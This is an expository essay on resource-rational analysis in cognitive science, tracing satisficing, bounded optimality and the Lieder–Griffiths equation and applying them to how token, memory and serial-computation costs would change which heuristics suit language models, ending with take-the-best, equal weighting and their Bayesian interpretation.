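# Resource-rational analysis and the heuristics of artificial agents

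## What resource-rational analysis says

Resource-rational analysis is a method in cognitive science for explaining why people think as they do, including the habits that look like mistakes. Working out the best answer takes time, memory and attention that a person could use for something else. A heuristic, which is a simple decision rule that ignores some information or skips some computation, can therefore be the better rule to have even if its answers are slightly worse. Researchers work out which heuristic would work best for a mind with given limits, then check whether people behave as though they followed it.

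*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) sets out the method at length. The method is based on resource rationality, which means using the mental strategy with the highest expected benefit minus a penalty for the computation it uses, among the strategies the agent's hardware can run. AI researchers in the 1980s and 1990s developed much of the theory while designing programs that had to act before they had finished computing. In principle, the theory applies to any agent that computes.

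### Expected utility and the cost of working it out

The older standard of rational choice, which resource rationality amends, is expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the chooser's point of view. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The weights are the outcomes' probabilities, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest average:

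a⋆ = argmax over a of Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is an act, o an outcome, p(o | a) the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the act, and u(o) its utility. "Argmax" means the act for which the sum comes out largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a small case. A bet loses €10 or wins €20 with equal chances, so on average it brings in €5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and the average drops to zero. Someone who cares only about money should prefer the first bet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if by this formula. (One condition: whoever ranks P above Q and Q above R must rank P above R.)

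The formula leaves out the cost of doing the calculation. The statistician Leonard Savage described this problem in 1967. To comply with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that took this cost into account, but suspected that any such theory would lead to paradox.

### Simon and the house sale

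Twelve years earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon had criticized the same formula as a description of how people choose. Economists of the time assumed an "economic man" with wide knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and the skill to calculate which option ranks highest. Simon found no evidence that people perform, or could perform, these calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed models in which the chooser has only the information and computing power that real organisms have.

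Simon's example is a man selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. He sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and sells to the first buyer who meets it. In 1956 Simon called this strategy satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough and then stopping the search. The chooser's threshold, called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a seller who starts too high does not wait forever.

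A satisficing seller can do almost as well as one who follows the ideal rule, which Simon derived in an appendix: each day, accept any offer that beats what you can expect from waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that one offer comes each day for three days, every price from $10,000 to $20,000 is equally likely, and the house must go on the third day. The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the right threshold for day two. With that threshold in place, waiting on day one is worth $16,250, which is the right threshold for day one. A seller who follows this plan can expect $16,953. One who simply asks for $15,000 on the first two days, and takes whatever comes on the third, can expect $16,875, only $78 less. A carelessly chosen threshold loses more, with a seller who asks only $12,500 giving up about $780 compared with the ideal plan.

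Simon's main objection to the ideal rule was that the seller needs virtually complete knowledge of how likely each offer is on every later day. Chess was a more extreme example, since eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By searching for a clearly good move instead of the best one, Simon cut the lines worth examining in two positions to fewer than 100.

Simon also suggested in the 1955 paper that part of what a theorist calls the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism, so limits on computing are fixed conditions of a choice, like prices and weather. He considered subtracting the cost of searching from the payoff and looking for the best balance, but set the idea aside because an organism does not generally know what its own search costs.

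Psychologists studied the mind's limits but mostly set optimisation aside. From the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman catalogued cognitive biases, which are systematic departures of judgments or choices from logic, probability theory or expected utility, and traced them to fast, fallible heuristics. Others, closer to Simon, studied ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which people use it. Lieder and Griffiths complain that so many heuristics were proposed that nobody could say in advance which one a person would use in a new situation. The claim that people have limited minds is compatible with almost any behaviour, so getting predictions from it required specifying the best use of a limited mind.

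### Bounded optimality

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian supplied the missing definition in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They wanted a standard that a real machine could meet. A perfectly rational chess player makes the best move at every instant, which no computer can do because finding the move takes time. A program could search until it found the best move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A program could also decide, before each move, which computations would be most useful and when to stop. This is called metareasoning, and doing it perfectly is often harder than the chess problem it was meant to simplify.

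Russell and Subramanian escaped the regress by changing what gets optimised. They compare whole programs instead of moves or trains of thought. Take a machine M, the set L_M of all programs that M can run, and a range of environments E. The value V(l, M, E) of a program l is the utility that M collects, on average over those environments, when it runs l. The bounded-optimal program is

l⋆ = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

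A program is boundedly optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same hardware could run. Such a program always exists. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best average results at tournament chess. The definition doesn't need to treat delay separately, because a slow program loses games, which lowers its average results.

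For simple machines, they could prove which program is best. Their example is a mail sorter that reads an address and sends the letter to a bin. It has several procedures for reading, and procedure i delivers quality qᵢ after time tᵢ. If there is a known deadline, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If instead each second lowers the score by a fixed amount c, the best program is the single procedure with the largest qᵢ − c·tᵢ. For example, if a crude reader achieves quality 0.6 in one second and a careful reader achieves 0.9 in five, the careful reader scores higher when c is 0.05, by 0.65 to 0.55. When c is 0.1, the crude reader scores higher, by 0.5 to 0.4. Whether the shortcut is a mistake therefore depends on c, even with the same letters and readers.

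### From machines to people

Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, brought these ideas together with psychology and neuroscience. They begin with a driver heading to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead, just before the last exit for miles. The driver has to pick a route, but first has to decide how long to think about it, how far ahead to imagine, and whether to stop rehearsing the talk. In their simplest model, the value of the answer rises more and more slowly with thinking time, while the loss from delay rises steadily. It is best to stop when the value exceeds the loss by the largest amount. An early AI system for respiratory emergencies worked this way. It repeatedly narrowed its upper and lower bounds on a quantity describing the patient's condition, estimated the value of narrowing them further, and recommended treatment once that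 estimate reached zero.

Applied to people, the argument explains some errors as by-products of saving mental effort. For example, most readers of "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped" take "brought" as the main verb and stumble at the last word. The sentence means that the woman who was brought the sandwich tripped. Gershman and colleagues reproduce a simulation of a reader that keeps only 20 samples of possible parses at a time. It often discards the correct parse early, because that parse looks unlikely at first, and cannot recover it at the end. With unlimited memory the error would disappear. The simulation does not show whether 20 samples is the best trade-off between accuracy and effort for a human reader.

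### The best heuristic for a given brain

Lieder and Griffiths turned bounded optimality into a recipe for psychologists. Their most general formula ranks whole minds by how well each would do over a lifetime, which nobody can calculate. So they cut life into episodes, each with one decision or inference, and look for the best heuristic for an episode:

h⋆(s₀, B, E) = argmax over h in H_B of { 𝔼[u(result) | s₀, h, E, B] − 𝔼[cost(tₕ, ρ, λ) | h, s₀, B, E] }

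The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The rest reads as follows:

- h is a heuristic, and H_B is the set of heuristics that the brain B can execute.
- s₀ is the starting situation: what the person has observed of the world, together with what they already believe.
- E is the environment, which fixes how likely each situation and outcome is.
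- u(result) is the utility of the judgment, decision or change of belief that the heuristic produces.
- tₕ is how long the heuristic takes, and ρ is the amount of mental resources that it uses or blocks meanwhile.
- λ is the opportunity cost of those resources, meaning what one unit of them could have earned elsewhere in one unit of time.

The first average is the old expected utility, and the second measures the resources used in thinking. Lieder's summary of his doctoral thesis, *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, gives a simpler version for choosing among strategies: expected reward minus γ times expected duration, where γ is the value of a unit of the person's time. This is the mail sorter's rule, stated in averages. A third version replaces the true environment E with whatever information about it the person's experience and evolutionary history have supplied, since nobody can adapt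 to facts that have affected neither.

Lieder and Griffiths describe resource-rational analysis in five steps, each of which can be illustrated with a gambling game from Lieder's thesis. A player chooses among seven bets whose payoffs depend on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One colour is much likelier than the others, no payoff exceeds 25 cents, and looking at a payoff costs the equivalent of one cent.

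1. Describe the mental ability as a problem with an ideal solution. Here the ideal is to pick the bet with the highest expected payoff.
2. Postulate what the mind can do towards solving it, what each operation costs, and what extra accuracy is worth. Here the player inspects payoffs one at a time, at a cent each.
3. Find the procedure that best trades accuracy against cost. A learning algorithm did this for the game and returned a rule: look only at payoffs for the likeliest colour, and take the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more.
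4. Compare the predictions with what people do. In an experiment, people used this rule very often in games where it was the best one.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the account of the problem or of the mind's limits and go round again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

The rule from step three is a form of satisficing. Simon proposed satisficing from everyday observation and left the aspiration level to trial and error. Here both the rule and its aspiration level of 16 cents follow from the costs.

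### Who does the optimising

In resource-rational analysis, evolution, childhood development and learning solve the problem of choosing a heuristic beforehand, and the person just applies the resulting rule. Lieder and Griffiths reject reading the equation as a claim that people mentally evaluate every available heuristic before choosing one. They contrast their theory with George Stigler's 1961 account, in which shoppers themselves weigh the time spent comparing prices against the likely saving. Solving the problem beforehand also answers, at least in part, Simon's worry about unknown search costs. The seller of the house need not know what he loses by deliberating, provided some earlier process penalised rules that took too long.

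People have more than one heuristic, so they make some choices between them on the spot. Lieder models this choice as a forecast that takes little computation. A person learns from experience to predict how well and how fast each strategy will work, based on a few features of the problem, and picks the one with the best forecast. Gershman and colleagues likewise allow for both adaptation in advance and metareasoning in the moment.

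A heuristic that worked well on average in the environment that shaped it can fail badly in an unusual case or a new environment, and one such failure is not evidence against the theory. Because evolution and learning have limits too, Lieder and Griffiths expect people's heuristics to fall somewhat short of h⋆.

The shortfall is relevant to a second misreading, that the theory implies people are rational. Lieder and Griffiths call it a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about goals and limits into exact models, and write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Lieder's thesis summary goes further and presents resource rationality as a "normative standard" for how people ought to think. People fell short of that standard in gambling games of the kind just described, where they were, on average, at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. The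 two descriptions are compatible because a researcher can compute h⋆ and compare people with it without assuming that they reach it. The fifth step even allows a researcher who has made a reasonable attempt to model people's limits to end the analysis while their behavior still differs greatly from the prediction. Critics, however, think researchers have too much freedom to revise those limits.

### Another machine in place of the brain

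The brain enters the equation only as the parameter B, which determines which heuristics are available, what results they give and what resources they use. No term refers to neurons or to anything else that only a living thing could have. Lieder and Griffiths restrict B to what is biologically feasible because they study people. For example, they suppose that a mind can count and recall memories but has no built-in operation for Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Russell and Subramanian used a computer, M, where Lieder and Griffiths use the brain. If M replaces B, the equation defines the best heuristic for that computer, and the environment and utilities can stay the same.

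Anyone who applies the equation to a machine instead of a person needs a new account of the machine's operations and the resources each one uses, because a figure for human working memory doesn't apply to a data centre. They also need a process that does the optimising. An artificial agent did not evolve, so its designers or its training must do what evolution and learning do for people. The equation defines the best heuristic whether or not any such process finds it.

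### Language models and their training

For the AI systems that researchers now compare most often with people, that process is training. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and continues it. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The word "cat" is usually a single token, while a rare word breaks into several. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

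Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text, much of it written by people, and after each batch adjust the weights to make the tokens that came next a little more probable. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or arithmetic. The model acquires whatever procedures it has for these because they improve its predictions. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as examples of helpful answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system or human raters grade them, and the training algorithm makes well-graded answers more likely.

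The network in such a model consists of layers. Each layer is a serial step, meaning that it needs the output of the layer before it, but within a layer the hardware performs a vast number of operations at once. In the standard design the number of layers is fixed, so the model runs the same number of serial steps for an easy next token as for a hard one. It can run more only by writing more tokens, because each new token becomes input to the next run.

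A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The training typically rewards correct final answers to mathematics or programming problems. An ordinary model asked for 17 × 24 may answer immediately, while a reasoning model can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. It may write a few dozen tokens for one problem and many thousands for another, and every token takes time and electricity.

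## What the theory predicts when computation costs change

The best heuristic for an agent depends on the relative scarcity of its memory, parallel computation, serial time, data and communication. The mail sorter's choice between its crude and careful readers, for example, depended on how much a second's delay mattered. These scarcities are very different for an AI system and a person, so the resource-rational equation will often give them different heuristics for the same task. Memory and parallel computation have become very plentiful for machines, but serial computation has not become plentiful to the same degree, so human shortcuts that save it may also be useful to machines.

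### Three human limits

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to three limits. People have little time to learn, a single brain with fixed computing capacity, and no way to copy the contents of that brain directly into another. These limits compound because people cannot make up for a brain's limited capacity by thinking for longer than a lifetime or by using someone else's brain.

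People have limited time, so they have limited data to learn from. Even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience, and a person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn. People therefore need good inductive biases, which are whatever a learner brings to a problem besides the data. Developers of AI systems can often buy more data instead. Griffiths notes that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens, which he likens to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

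The limit on communication almost disappears for a neural network, because what it has learned is stored in its weights, which a computer can copy like any other file. Simon made a similar point about computer programs in 1983. According to Scott's *Learning* (1983), he observed that people pass expertise to one another slowly, while a program's knowledge can simply be copied to any number of machines. He doubted that there was much point in giving computers human-like learning. Scott replied that copying only spreads knowledge some machine already has, and that experts often cannot explain their knowledge well enough for anyone to program it.

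Developers of language models now pay for one long training run and then copy the result. Because the cost is spread across the copies, a developer can spend far more on learning than would make sense for a single agent, and has less reason to limit the number of training examples.

Griffiths illustrates the limit on computation with the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have shown, with a great deal of computing, that 20 moves are enough to solve the cube from any position. The fastest human solvers take around 50. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table, while the human methods fit in a booklet. A human solver accepts some 30 extra moves to save a huge amount of memory and search. (Storage has a price for machines too. The cube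 has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so practical solving programs combine much smaller tables with search.)

Griffiths similarly explains subgoals as a consequence of limited computation, and argues that an agent with enough of it could plan all the way to the final goal. Early AI researchers modeled their programs on human problem solving, and had them break tasks into parts. Go experts have found some moves by AI programs alien because they could not see their purpose. The programs chose those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later. In *Less is More*, Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues (2025) also attribute the human habit of splitting problems to limits on time, computing power and working memory, and write that current AI lacks this type of constraint.

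Some machines do face human limits. Griffiths expects more human-like learning where data are scarce, as in particle physics, or where a program has to adapt quickly to a new user. Systems that must decide in time might also borrow strategies from people. A machine would face all three limits at once only if it were self-contained and worked in real time on a wide range of tasks, and engineers can usually avoid building one. An exception he gives is a space probe with little power and a slow link to Earth.

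### What memory, speed and tokens cost

Griffiths treats computation as one limit. For a language model it helps to price storage, parallel work and serial work separately.

Psychologists commonly put human working memory, the information a person can keep in mind at once, at about four items. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the context window, the longest text it can take in at once. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of its size, which is roughly 190,000 words of English, or two novels. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because one item in a person's working memory can stand for a whole familiar idea, and a model can overlook a sentence in its context.

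The model also needs computation to use the text once it is in context. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each token draws information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which scores every earlier token for relevance. In the standard form, a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 scores each time attention runs. That makes about 500,000 scores for 1,000 tokens and 33 billion for 256,000, so a text 256 times as long needs about 65,000 times as many scores.

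Comparisons of speed can mislead in a different way. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs billions of cycles. But a language model that has, plausibly, 80 layers and writes 100 tokens a second completes only 8,000 layers a second. Firing a neuron and running a layer are not equal units of work, but the machine's lead in serial steps looks closer to a factor of tens than of millions. Its lead in parallel work is much larger. If the same model has 70 billion weights, each layer performs close to a billion multiplications for every token.

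An older contrast comes from chess. Griffiths (2019, *Humans*) guessed in a talk that Garry Kasparov could evaluate about three moves a second using as much energy as a light bulb, and that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, could evaluate about 100,000. The guess for Deep Blue was far too low, since the computer examined more than 100 million positions a second. Kasparov stayed competitive by being very selective about which moves to consider.

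Developers usually charge for language models by the token, and a token the model writes typically costs several times as much as one it reads. One reason is that the hardware can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to produce the answer one token at a time. Suppose written tokens cost $10 per million and the model writes 100 a second. A thousand tokens of reasoning then cost one cent and take ten seconds. Ten copies running in parallel, each writing a thousand tokens about the same question, cost ten cents and still take ten seconds, while one copy that writes ten thousand tokens costs the same but takes 100 seconds.

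### Why a transformer runs out of serial steps

Ten copies of an agent cannot always replace one copy that works ten times as long. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to explain why in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. In an easy puzzle, a solver can work out many blanks independently, so a team could fill them in at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each number depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. Both puzzles may need the same total work, but extra processors speed up only the easy one.

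A transformer's fixed number of layers limits the serial steps it can run before it writes the next token. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this limit precise for transformers whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. It proves that anything such a transformer computes in one pass can also be computed by a circuit whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer, though the circuit may need to be wider. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, some of which take a majority vote of their inputs, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

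Computer scientists believe but have not proved that circuits like these cannot solve some fairly simple problems for inputs of every size, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that the restriction comes from parallelism itself, and that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Easy parallelism also makes training at a massive scale possible, so developers would find it hard to give up.

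Writing out intermediate steps gets around the restriction. An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 80,000 layers. How much this helps depends on the number of tokens, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023):

- If the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 steps for an input of 1,000 tokens), the model gains little.
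- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine. This is a device that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, like a combination lock.
- If it grows as some power of the length, the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual theoretical standard for a feasible problem.

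These results describe what a slightly idealised transformer could do with the right weights. Training may not find those weights.

The extra tokens also have to carry results forward. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) considered a model that receives blank tokens after its input. The blanks let the model do more work in parallel but add no serial depth, because no blank contains the result of an earlier pass. Running the same block of layers repeatedly does add depth.

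For some problems, a fixed number of layers may still be enough for texts of practical length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can simulate a finite-state machine with few layers. The layers combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so doubling the length of the input takes only about four more layers. A model with 32 layers can handle 107 symbols this way, and one with 80 layers can handle about 440,000, more than the 256,000-token context window. But nobody knows a comparable way to compress the hardest serial problems, so on those a model has to write out the steps or accept an approximate answer.

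Liu and colleagues acknowledge that approximation may often be good enough. Their hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of a problem. In practice, a parallel method may serve as a heuristic that solves most cases or gets close enough to the right answer. They also suggest that language models learn both shallow heuristics and slower, more general procedures in pretraining, and fall back on the heuristics when they have too little computation for an answer.

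Machines can take only a limited number of serial steps, which weakens the case that they can do without subgoals. Cheap parallel hardware does not let a transformer skip a long chain of dependent steps. It has to solve one part, write down the result and continue from there, as a person does with pencil and paper. The reasoning model used subgoals in this way when it worked out 17 × 24 from two smaller products.

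### How many samples to take

A simple choice between two options shows how much it matters whether computation is serial or parallel. Suppose an agent decides by sampling. It imagines how things might turn out, notes which option that favours, repeats this a few times and chooses the option favoured most often. A right choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. Each sample favours the right option with probability 0.7, independently of the others.

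One sample is right 70% of the time. With three samples, all are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation gives 83.7% for five samples and 92.2% for eleven.

First suppose that the samples run one after another. Each takes one unit of time, and acting on the decision takes A units. If a majority of k samples is right with probability q(k), the reward per unit of time is

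q(k) / (A + k)

When acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample (A = 5), an agent that draws one sample per decision earns 0.7/6, or about 0.117 per unit of time, while an agent that draws three earns 0.784/8, or 0.098. The first agent does better because it decides quickly and moves on to the next choice. One sample beats three until A reaches about 16, and eleven samples become the best number only when A reaches about 79.

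Now suppose that the samples run in parallel and finish together. Extra samples take no extra time, but each costs 0.01, or one hundredth of the reward for a right answer. The agent should choose k to maximise

q(k) − 0.01k

Going from nine samples to eleven raises accuracy by 2.06 percentage points, slightly more than the 2-point computation cost. Going from eleven to thirteen adds only about 1.6 points at the same cost, so the best number is eleven. If the cost falls to 0.001 per sample, the agent should take 31 samples and will be right 99% of the time.

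When samples are drawn one at a time, a machine that samples and acts a thousand times faster than a person should take the same number of samples, because A, the ratio of action time to sampling time, is the same. It should take more if sampling has sped up more than acting, for example because the program has to wait for a slow robot arm or for someone to reply to an email.

This example adapts an argument by Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, who wanted to know why people often seem to decide on the basis of one or a few samples. Their own model is less favourable to sampling. Each sample is a draw from the agent's beliefs, which are as accurate as the evidence allows. If those beliefs give one option a probability p of being right, then even an agent that consults them perfectly is right only p of the time. Writing q for the chance that the majority picks the likelier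 option, accuracy is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With p = 0.7, one sample gives 58% accuracy and three give 61%, and accuracy cannot exceed 70% however many samples the agent takes. Vul and colleagues also assume that the agent does not know p beforehand, that all values from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, and that sampling takes time but uses no other resource. Then a decision based on one sample is right two thirds of the time on average, compared with three quarters for an agent that uses its full beliefs.

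Vul and colleagues found that if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If there is no penalty for wrong answers and a sample takes as long as an action, the agent should not sample at all. For example, if a guess takes one second and a right answer earns a dollar, an agent choosing between two options can make 100 random guesses in 100 seconds and expect to win $50. With one sample before each decision, it has time for only 50 decisions and would have to get every one right to earn as much. The best number of samples stayed low when the agent could stop early once the evidence clearly favoured one option. It rose to as many as 75 when the agent had more options and sampling was very quick.

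### When samples share their errors

The case for buying eleven parallel samples depends on their errors being independent. Copies of one language model share weights and training text, so they are likely to share misconceptions. Suppose that on one problem in five a misconception makes every copy wrong, and that on the rest each copy is independently right 87.5% of the time. A single copy is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875). But a majority of eleven is right only 79.9% of the time, compared with 92.2% if all errors were independent, and no number of copies can exceed 80%. At a price of 0.01 each, the best number to buy drops from eleven to five.

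Voting can even lower accuracy. If each copy has only a 40% chance of being right on some problem, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time. More copies help with random errors, but correcting an error the copies share takes a different model or new information. An agent that can get neither may do best with a handful of samples, even if more would take little computation.

### Which shortcuts should fade, persist or appear

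Some biases should also weaken when sampling takes less computation. In his talk, Griffiths argued that people who can imagine only a few outcomes do well to give extra weight to extreme ones. His example is Russian roulette, where one of six chambers holds a bullet. Someone who imagines five outcomes in proportion to their probability has a 40% chance of never picturing the fatal one, and it takes 38 samples to push that chance below one in a thousand. A person deciding quickly is safer with a bias towards imagining the bullet. A machine that can run 38 samples in parallel needs the bias much less, but it would need about 6,900 samples to be as sure of including an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand. Machines might therefore still benefit from overweighting very rare disasters.

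Agents with large context windows face a different problem, that of choosing what to read. Suppose an agent has 40 documents of 5,000 tokens each, which all fit in its window of 256,000 tokens. Reading them all at $2 per million tokens costs 40 cents. Reading the first 200 tokens of each and then finishing the three that look best costs less than five cents. The shortcut is worth using if the unread text would have added less than about 35 cents to the value of the answer.

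People skim too, mostly to save time. Selective reading has a further benefit for a transformer, because each token it generates requires new attention scores for the text already in its context. Deleting text can therefore reduce computation even when the context has room for it.

In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) proposes an agent with separate costs for observation, action, computation and memory. He predicts that an agent which adjusts how much it observes, acts and deliberates as it goes will outperform one with the same total budget and a fixed schedule. Csaky notes that deciding how to divide the budget also uses resources, which could cancel the gain. The proposal is a research agenda, so the prediction still needs to be tested.

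All these predictions assume that training or design has pushed the agent towards the best heuristic for its costs. Training that rewards only correct answers, with no penalty for token use, does little to encourage shortcuts that save tokens. In the table, "published" marks a prediction stated in the named source, and "derived" marks one that follows from applying the equation to the costs above.

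| Shortcut | What it saves | Prediction for AI systems | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a compact method instead of storing many solutions | Storage | Fades where storage is cheap enough | Published: Griffiths |
| Relying on strong inductive biases to learn from few examples | Data | Fades where data are plentiful | Published: Griffiths |
| Deciding from one or a few samples | Parallel computation | Fades if the samples' errors are independent | Derived |
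| Overweighting extreme outcomes | Parallel computation | Fades, except for very rare outcomes | Derived |
| Using a shallow approximation for a long chain of dependent steps | Serial steps | Persists when the model has little computation per answer | Published: Liu and colleagues |
| Breaking a problem into subgoals | Serial steps | Persists in transformers | Derived; Griffiths expects no need for it given enough computation |
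| Taking the first good-enough option in a one-by-one search | Serial steps | Persists | Derived |
| Skimming, or deleting text that would fit in the context window | Reading and attention | Appears, or becomes more important | Derived; Csaky publishes a broader prediction about dividing a budget |

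## Arguments that different machines would reach the same shortcuts

The predictions so far are based on agents' resource constraints, with a shortcut fading when the resource it saves becomes plentiful. Agents with very different constraints might still arrive at the same shortcuts. They may learn from the same environment, where scarce and noisy data can favour a simple rule even when computation is unlimited. Or they may all take in information one piece at a time, which some researchers believe makes certain biases unavoidable.

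### Take-the-best and equal weighting

The argument from the environment comes from research on ecological rationality, which Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) review in *Homo Heuristicus*. Much of this research concerns judgments about which of two things ranks higher on some scale, such as which of two cities has more people. The person judging relies on cues, which here are yes-or-no facts about each city. A cue's validity is the proportion of times it points to the right city, out of the times it favors one city over the other. This table uses two imaginary cities.

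| Cue | Validity | City A | City B | Weight if cues are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capital | 90% | Yes | No | 2.20 |
| Top-league football team | 75% | No | Yes | 1.10 |
| University | 65% | No | Yes | 0.62 |
| Airport | 60% | Yes | Yes | 0.41 |

Someone using the take-the-best heuristic checks the cues from most to least valid, stops at the first one that differs between the cities, and picks the city it favours. Here the cue in the first row differs, so they stop there and pick City A. Someone using equal weighting, also called tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city and picks City B, by three to two.

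The last column can be used to weigh all the cues together. If the cues are independent, the right weight for a cue of validity v is the logarithm of its odds of being correct, ln(v / (1 − v)). The capital cue adds 2.20 for City A, while football and the university add 1.72 for City B, so City A is the better bet. Take-the-best gave the same answer after one cue. If the capital cue were only 80% valid, its weight would fall to 1.39 and City B would be the better bet. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that, with independent cues, take-the-best is optimal if each cue's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the less valid ones. The weights in the table narrowly meet this condition.

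### How less information can predict better

Gigerenzer's group expected take-the-best to lose a little accuracy in exchange for its simplicity. Experienced decision theorists guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than multiple regression, which computes the cue weights that best fit past data. The group compared take-the-best with regression and equal weighting on 20 data sets, using questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has more dropouts, and tested each method on cases it had not seen. Regression fitted the past data best, but take-the-best and equal weighting both predicted new cases more accurately on average. Take-the-best needed 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

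Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance + noise

A method fitted to different samples from the same environment will usually make different predictions. Its statistical bias is the gap between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the error that no method can remove. A flexible method has low bias because it can match almost any pattern, but it also fits chance patterns in a particular sample, which raises its variance.

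They illustrate this with samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. The more complicated the curve they fitted, the better it matched the 30 days. But a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, made the best predictions for other days. They also invented a climate whose true curve had degree 3. A curve of degree 2 predicted its temperatures better than a curve of degree 10, even though only the degree 10 curve could match the true one.

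The advantage of a simple rule therefore depends on how much data there is. Suppose a simple rule has a squared bias of 0.04 and almost no variance, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 2/n after n examples. Leaving noise aside, the flexible method's error after 20 examples is 0.10, compared with about 0.04 for the simple rule. The errors are about equal at 50 examples, and after 1,000 the flexible method's error falls to 0.002.

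Take-the-best keeps its variance low by ignoring correlations between cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton compare it with a version that re-estimates each cue's validity given the cues already checked. That version fits past data better, but it predicted city sizes less well. But in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues, it predicted better than take-the-best, even though take-the-best had no bias there.

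Equal weighting has done well in investment, where returns are very noisy. A study that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite compared 14 optimising methods, each using ten years of stock data, with dividing the money equally among the options. None of the 14 consistently earned better returns across seven investment problems.

This argument does not depend on computation being limited, so it applies to a data centre as much as to a brain. But an agent with plenty of data and computation has little reason to use either heuristic, because more examples reduce the variance of flexible methods. Those examples must be relevant to the question, and a machine that has read billions of pages may still have only a few dozen comparable cases when it forecasts an election.

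### The Bayesian reply

Even when data are scarce, an agent may do best to use all of them, but cautiously. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) prove that both heuristics are limiting cases of Bayesian inference. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, its beliefs before seeing the data. The stronger the prior, the less the data can change those beliefs.

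Their account of equal weighting builds on ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights that minimise

(sum of squared prediction errors) + θ · (sum of squared weights)

With θ at zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ represents a stronger prior belief that the weights are small, and makes the method less sensitive to chance variation in the sample. Parpart and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which way each cue points, for example that capitals tend to be larger. As the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and their ratios approach one. Only these ratios affect the choice between two options, so in the limit the agent counts the cues favouring each option.

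The prior used for take-the-best is different and suppresses only what the agent learns about correlations between cues. In the limit, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity. If the agent then decides by whichever cue gives the strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best. This decision rule is a separate assumption, and the same prior leads to equal weighting under a different rule. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores correlations but not why it stops at one cue.

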